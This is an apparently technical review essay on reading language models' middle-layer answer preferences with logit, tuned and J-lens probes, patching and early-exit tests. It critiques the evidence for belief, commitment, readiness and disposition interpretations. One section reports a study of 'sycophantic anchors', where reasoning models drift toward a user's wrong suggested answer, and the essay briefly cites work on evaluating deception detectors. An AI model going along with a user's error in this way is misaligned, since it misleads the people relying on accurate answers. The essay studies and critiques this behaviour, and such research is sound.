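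| Type of question | Logit lens (%) | J-lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89 | 92 |
| Two linked facts | 39 | 43 |
| Deduction or tracking a changing situation | 53 | 63 |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 7 | 5 |

Searching every cell makes it easier to find an answer by chance, but plausible wrong answers ranked first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types. In the ordering puzzles, wrong answers ranked first more often than right ones. The model probably needs the written steps for these puzzles, whereas for many simple facts it has an answer before it starts writing. The experiment included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the early answer or works the problem out again.

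Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, intervened on an early signal of whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict this decision before the first reasoning token. Pushing the vectors along the decision direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it. Early signals can therefore affect both the reasoning and the decision, but the wide range makes it hard to say how often they do.

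#### Changing the written conclusion

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, tested whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. Reasoning helped the models. On maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.1% with its reasoning and 77.5% when the researchers replaced it with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". These scores cover only responses that finished within the length limit and had the right format.

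For the swaps, the researchers wrote pairs of questions in which changing one condition reverses the right answer. In one pair, the first question is "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the second replaces the pentagon with a hexagon. Each model wrote reasoning for both questions, so the two texts differed in length and wording. The researchers gave both texts the same closing phrases and added padding tokens to make them equally long. After filtering, 59 pairs remained for the Llama model, 67 for the larger Qwen model and 22 for the smaller Qwen model.

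Zhang, Lin and colleagues then patched the token that names the answer at the end of the reasoning, which moved the final logit difference by up to about half of the gap between the two runs. They call the intervention highly effective at flipping the answer, but if the two runs' logit differences are equal in size and opposite in sign, moving halfway only produces a tie. The incomplete effect isn't surprising, since the question and the rest of the reasoning still supported the original answer.

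The effect of patching this token faded in the middle layers, where patching the tokens before the final answer began to have an effect. This is the same kind of handoff as in the Dallas example, here from the written conclusion to the position that produces the answer. The models' middle layers also contain attention heads that follow the reasoning step by step while the model writes its answer.

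The swap shows that a stated conclusion affects the final answer, but not that the steps before it do. The model may simply copy the number from the conclusion. One of the two closing phrases put the conclusion inside the same formatting command that precedes the final answer, and patching had a larger effect with that phrase. The model may have copied what followed the command the first time, which would explain the larger effect. To test whether the steps affect the answer, researchers would have to change an earlier step and let the model rewrite everything after it.

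#### Sentences that turn a model towards the user

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did regenerate the text. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The user first had a short conversation with the model, often about a personal worry, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

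They define the importance of sentence $s_k$ in the reasoning as

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_{1:k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_{1:k})$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the share of 20 new continuations that end in the right answer. If 16 of 20 continuations are right before a sentence and 4 of 20 are right after it, its importance is 0.6. A sentence that scores at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor.

In one example, a user asks which geological events are most common at the edges of tectonic plates. The user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation, but the right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. The log-probability ratio favours the right answer by 5.4 until the model's fifth sentence, which refers to the village and leans towards the user's suggestion. The ratio then drops to −2.4.

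Duszenko and colleagues say that the model has now committed to the wrong answer. But the next sentence raises the ratio by 2.4, back to about zero, so by this measure the model was undecided again.

The number of anchors also casts doubt on the idea that they commit the model to an answer. The Llama-based model's 509 responses contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but most responses had none, so the affected ones had about ten each, in texts of roughly 20 sentences. By definition, an anchor lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, so after two of them accuracy must recover before there can be another. With ten anchors, the model's likely answer would have to change back and forth repeatedly. Either most anchors don't commit the model to an answer, or the labels don't match the printed definition.

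Anchors appeared in 87% of the responses that ended in agreement and in 13% of the correct ones. Duszenko and colleagues infer that correct reasoning is spread over many sentences, while agreement depends on a few. A simpler explanation is that the models started out likely to be right, so their accuracy had room to fall a long way but couldn't rise by 50 points unless it fell first.

They also trained probes to find out when the agreement begins. Accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the end of the anchor, compared with 50% for chance. They conclude that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The increase supports the first claim, but 68% is well above chance, so the prompt may already contain some of the bias. The probe's task is also harder at the prompt, because every sentence in a response shares the same prompt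 vector.

The probes may partly detect the wording of the reasoning. In one comparison, a classifier given only the text scored 15.2 percentage points below the probe for the Llama-based model, about the same as the probe for the larger Qwen model, and 8.7 points above the probe for Falcon-H1R. Only the Llama result is good evidence of an internal signal that isn't in the text.

### How to measure an answer that depends on generated text

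If a model reasons before answering the helium question, the user's opinion can affect the answer directly or by changing what the model writes. A comparison just before the final letter mixes the two effects. **Fixing the text** separates them. The researcher saves the reasoning from each run and combines each prompt with each text. In this invented example, the numbers show D's lead over B:

| | Reasoning from the plain run | Reasoning from the opinion run |
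|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt with the opinion | 3 | −3 |

With the text held fixed, the opinion lowers D's lead by 1, while changing the text lowers it by 6. Almost all of the opinion's effect would therefore go through the written reasoning. Keeping the text fixed also makes the columns after the prompt line up again. However, some combinations are unnatural, such as reasoning that mentions the user's opinion after a prompt without one.

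A fixed text is only one of many that the model could have written. **Resampling** shows how the answer varies across them, but it is noisy and takes a lot of compute. With 20 continuations and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, or 16 for the difference between two sets. A threshold of 50 points is well above this error. Duszenko and colleagues also tried a threshold of 10 points, and 45% of sentences passed it, many probably by chance. Their study needed over 200,000 continuations for 509 responses.

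Measuring at several points takes fewer resources. The researcher can stop the text at the end of the prompt and after each sentence of reasoning, add a phrase such as "the answer is", and plot the preference across the layers. Each curve shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which may differ from its answer after more reasoning.

The points should include some well before the answer appears. In one of their tasks, Han and colleagues could recover a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's final answer 86% of the time one token before the conclusion first named it, 39% of the time four tokens before, and only at chance sixteen tokens before. The 86% may again mostly reflect the word the model was about to write.

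Earlier positions can also reveal an answer that the model later loses. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a study by Mehrafarin and colleagues in which patching vectors from a chain of reasoning recovered the right answer even though the chain ended with a wrong one.

After intervening in the middle of a text, researchers need to let the model finish the text to see whether its final answer changes. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues took the vector from just before the Qwen model named one candidate and replaced it with a vector from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

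## What a middle-layer preference can be taken to mean

Suppose D leads B by 1 at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. Researchers describe such a lead in at least four ways, and each description makes different predictions:

| Reading | What the lead would mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional belief | The model currently takes D to be more likely, and later layers revise this estimate | Later layers move the preference in a direction someone could have predicted at layer 20, or the lead fails to predict the model's responses to other questions about the same fact |
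| Commitment | The answer is fixed, and later layers only pass it on | The run ends with B, or a modest push towards B after layer 20 changes the output |
| Readiness | The vector is close to one that the unembedding turns into "D" | A larger lead doesn't make D any easier to bring to the top of the output |
| Disposition | The model would say D if something prompted it to | Someone asks and the model doesn't say D, or removing the lead leaves the reply unchanged |

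### Betting against the curve

The belief reading is attractive because many preference trajectories look like an opinion forming. They start near zero, waver, and then become firm. Belrose and colleagues argue that logit-lens curves can't be the beliefs of a rational agent, because their changes are too predictable. Someone who expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow should already be more confident today. If $p_\ell$ is the probability of a token at layer $\ell$, $p_L$ its probability at the last layer, and $I_\ell$ all the information available at layer $\ell$, a rational belief satisfies

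$$p_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\,p_L \mid I_\ell\,]$$

The logit lens breaks this rule. Suppose it gives the word "the" an average probability of 0.5% at some layer, while the last layer gives it 5%. A bookmaker uses the lens's probabilities to price tickets that pay £1 if the next word is "the". A ticket costs half a penny on average and, if the last layer's probabilities are accurate, pays back an average of five pence. A customer who keeps buying can expect to win an unlimited amount. The bias measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B was 4 bits, a factor of 16, which is larger than the factor of 10 in this example.

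This is a good argument against treating the logit lens's probabilities as beliefs. The model could still have beliefs, because it could encode a well-calibrated estimate in a form that the lens can't decode.

The tuned lens removes most of the bias, but that doesn't make its readings beliefs. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if each token's probability, averaged over a large body of text, matches the final layer's average. A lens that ignored the prompt and always returned the final layer's average distribution would pass this test. The tuned lens is also trained to match the final layer, and a learned constant can account for much of the match in averages, so its low bias is largely a result of that training.

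A lens that is unbiased on ordinary text can still make predictable errors on the prompts under study. The activation swaps showed that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a user's opinion reaches the last position several layers before either letter is readable. If a lens still rates B and D equally at layer 14, anyone who knows that the user suggested B can predict that later readings will, on average, shift toward B. To satisfy the equation, the reading would have to shift as soon as the opinion arrived. An easy check is to fit a simple model that predicts the change in the logit difference after layer 14 from the vector at layer 14, and test it on new questions. If it predicts the direction of the change, the curve is not tracking a rational belief.

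### What a belief would have to predict

Perhaps rationality is too strict a standard, since people's beliefs are often biased too. Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a more practical standard in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether a single number can predict a model's responses to many different questions about the same fact.

They tested this on 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For every case, they made 16 requests. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one number $z$ for each case, between 0 and 1, and modelled each yes/no decision as

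$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $a_j$ is the response to request $j$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for all cases. A higher $z$ can therefore only make a given decision steadily more likely or steadily less likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour. For highly capable models, the $z$ inferred from one group of responses put the other responses in the right order in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

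This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models behave, but it comes entirely from finished outputs. A lead at layer 20 would have to pass the same kind of test. A researcher could run it by putting the question before the 16 requests. The vectors at the question would then be identical in every run, because a position can't draw on later text, and the researcher could check whether one reading there predicts all 16 responses. A lead for the letter D just before the model writes a letter has only been shown to predict that letter.

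Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict what the system does. On this view, the belief belongs to the whole model, since layer 20 doesn't produce behaviour by itself. The representational view requires an internal structure that reflects the proposition believed. A middle-layer vector could be such a structure, but a researcher would have to show that it represents "the answer is helium" and not merely the letter the model is about to write.

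### Are early layers guessing?

The most detailed version of the belief reading comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which applies the tuned lens to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. According to the paper, early layers have little information about the context, so they guess common words, and later layers refine these guesses. When the lens ranks a common word first at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the final output is a different word about 80% of the time. For rarer words, the final output almost always differs.

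The high rate of revision doesn't show that the model made a guess at all, although guessing common words would be sensible with no other information. A lens that produced the same common word for every prompt would also be wrong most of the time, because the ten most common tokens together make up only a third of the model's final predictions.

As mentioned earlier, the logit lens gives the opposite picture, with rarer tokens dominating the early layers. The paper attributes this to the logit lens's inability to decode early vectors and gives three reasons to trust the tuned lens:

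- **Average probabilities.** The tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it doesn't inflate them. The logit lens greatly underestimates them in early layers.
- **Retraining.** A new tuned lens, trained with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced a thousandfold, still made "the" its second most frequent first choice in early layers.
- **Depth.** The same training procedure produces the lens for every layer, but common words dominate only in early layers.

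These checks rule out a crude training fault, but they don't show whether the guess comes from the vector or the lens. Training rewards the lens for matching the final averages, so it should pass the first check whatever the early vectors contain. In the retraining test, the other common tokens kept their full weight, so a correction that raises "of" and "and" may also raise "the" if their unembedding columns are similar. The difference between early and late layers also fits the earlier suggestion that the lens falls back on average frequencies.

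The tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$ provides another explanation. If the later layers routinely add support for common words, the constant will include that support at layer 1, before those layers have run. The logit lens has no such constant, which would explain why it underestimates the same words. A researcher could check this by giving the tuned lens the average layer-1 vector instead of a real one. If the tuned lens still ranks a common word first, that ranking doesn't depend on the prompt.

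The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. If the lens ranks common words first by default, the correct word will reach the top rank early whenever it is a common one. The gap therefore may not support the paper's conclusion that easier words need less computation.

### Commitment

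The Hard Decision Layer is the strongest version of the commitment reading, but as we saw, Llama's accuracy kept rising well after that layer. Predictions for individual tokens can also change later. *LayerSkip* (2024), which trains models to produce usable output from earlier layers, gives an example from computer code. The model ranked "range" first as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range", so its preference at layer 7 matched the output even though it was not yet fixed.

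A rule that selects a layer once the preference has stopped changing will, by definition, select one after the last reversal, so testing whether the model has committed to an answer there requires an intervention.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes an experiment on Pythia-6.9B that copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When the vector was swapped in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When it was swapped in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", even though the layers after the swap could still attend to the multiple-choice question. By that depth, the vector had evidently fixed what kind of answer the model would give. That is less than fixing the answer itself, and the experiment revealed it only by replacing the whole vector.

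The tuned lens predicted this transition well in three of the four models. The predicted layer was the first where the top four tokens were the four option letters, or the top two were "positive" and "negative". In Llama-3-8B, the lens predicted the transition too late, partly because "neutral" stayed near the top although it wasn't an option. The swap still found the transition in that model.

In a model that writes out its reasoning, a strong reading may reflect only the next word. Han and colleagues showed this with probes, and they found the same pattern at each layer they tested from 20 to 32, not only the last. The probes' accuracy at reading the eventual answer fell from 86% just before the model wrote it to 39% two tokens after. A commitment should persist after the model states it. The information may have remained at an earlier position, but then the reading at any one position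 is a poor guide to whether the model has committed.

### Readiness and harder questions

A more modest reading is that the curve measures readiness, meaning how close the vector is to a form that the model can output. This does not imply that the model has accepted the answer. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to measure how close the vector already was to a readable answer, rather than what later layers would turn it into.

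They asked whether models use more layers for harder problems. They generated short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relationships. In one of the easiest, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "daughter". They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families on 100 stories of each length.

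In every model, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers onward. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the curves began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also answered poorly, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

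The researchers also changed one relationship in each story and swapped vectors between the two versions. In longer stories, information about that relationship left its original position at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last position earlier, but not in stories with more varied relationships. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these pretrained models limited, which seems right. Longer stories also have longer prompts, and the stories contain no irrelevant sentences, so the results can't separate the effect of more reasoning from that of more text. Adding sentences about unrelated people to the short stories would separate the two.

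Fine-tuning produced clearer results. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or using LoRA on the attention weights alone:

| | LoRA on attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stories of the trained lengths | yes | yes |
| Depth at which family words become readable | about the same as before | much earlier, especially in larger models |
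| Harder stories become readable later | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| Accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 relationships | maintained | lower |
| General language ability | kept | lost |

The LoRA models learned to solve the problems, but the answer became readable at about the same depth as before. This supports the readiness reading, because if the rise in the curve marked the point where a model computes the answer, we'd expect learning the task to move it. The result for fully trained models is harder to interpret, because their training rewarded only the answer word and may have changed both where they compute the answer and how early they put it into an output format.

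In Phi-4-Reasoning, a word can be ready for output in the middle layers without becoming the final output. On stories with ten relationships, the logit lens ranked the right word first up to 50% of the time in the middle layers, but only 10% at the end. The final top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format. If so, the model's preference among the family relationships hadn't changed, and a plot of "daughter" against "sister" might show no reversal.

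Belrose and colleagues instead measured a question's difficulty by how late in training Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing, and compared this with the layer at which the finished model's answer settled. With the tuned lens, answers learned later in training also tended to settle at later layers in all 11 tasks listed, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative in two tasks, including one where it was −0.34, compared with 0.59 under the tuned lens. Whether harder questions seem to need more layers can therefore depend on the lens.

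The readiness reading also has problems. Ruscio and Thompson's experiments showed that a right answer readable in the middle layers was no easier to restore than an unreadable one that had lost by a similar margin. It should have been easier if the lead measured distance from the output. A flat curve doesn't show that the answer is absent either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tried to read answers from 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens succeeded in 61, the tuned lens in one more, and a small nonlinear network in another five. No method worked in the remaining five. The network also seemed to read the colours of objects very well, but in a control it did at least as well on arbitrary labels.

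### "If the model stopped here"

People still commonly explain a middle-layer reading as the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that layer. Lincroft and colleagues give this explanation, then warn that the lens doesn't show what the model will say. The explanation is arithmetically correct, since applying the final normalisation and unembedding after layer 20 gives exactly the output of a network made of the first 20 layers and those two steps.

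But nobody trained that 20-layer network. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's predictions, so layer 20 learns to produce vectors that are useful to layer 21. Those vectors don't have to yield meaningful predictions when multiplied directly by the unembedding. The tuned lens and the J-lens each replace the missing layers with a different matrix. Including the version that uses the unembedding alone, there are three shortened networks, and the answer at layer 20 may depend on which one the researcher builds.

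Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested how well models work when they really do stop early. They gave the stopping rule an unrealistic advantage by letting it compare each layer with the final one before deciding. The table shows the largest share of layers that each model could skip while losing no more than about five points of accuracy on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

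| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU (%) | Layers skipped, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26 | 4.48 |

For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, skipping 0.18% of 32 layers means skipping about one layer every 17 tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the letter ranking was nearly final at the Hard Decision Layer, with 11 layers still to go. These results need not conflict, because both the models and the tests differ. Ranking four letters ignores every other token, whereas a model that stops at a middle layer has to choose from its whole vocabulary and continue writing. A lead for D at layer 25 may show that the model prefers D to the other three letters, but it doesn't show that the shortened model would write a letter at all.

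LayerSkip trains a model to stop early by randomly dropping layers during training, more often near the top, and by scoring predictions from earlier layers as well as the last. For such a model, "what it would answer if it stopped here" describes something it can do. But this training changes how the model uses its layers, so the result doesn't show what the original model would have answered if it stopped there.

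### What the model would say if asked

The J-lens comes closest to measuring a disposition, because it averages a vector's effect on what the model might write now or later. Gurnee and colleagues tested this reading by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. They also added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the vectors at the user's message. When the model reached the point of naming the thought, it usually gave that word, which it hadn't written earlier in its reply. The added vector therefore had little visible effect until the model had to name the thought, as we'd expect of a disposition.

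In another test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the chosen item's J-lens vector with another item's put the new item in the model's top five outputs 88% of the time. They also took a broader vector for each concept and split it into the part that J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked 59% of the time, though it made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder worked 5% of the time. The failure of the much larger remainder is more informative than the successes, which follow partly from the definition of the J-lens, since it finds directions that make the model write a given word.

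What a model is disposed to say also depends on what it is asked to do. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared among the top J-lens readings. The word did appear when the model was asked when the story took place. The model used the information both times, so a word's absence from the top readings doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

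For the helium pair, the disposition reading predicts something that nobody seems to have tested. If the J-lens still favours "helium" at layer 20 in the run where the model gives in and writes B, a follow-up question such as "Which gas is it really?" should produce "helium" more often than in runs where the J-lens favours "hydrogen". Removing the helium direction should reduce the difference. The test has to exclude the last few layers, because there the J-lens readings switch to the next token. A single J-lens curve can therefore show a disposition at layer 20 and readiness for output at layer 31.
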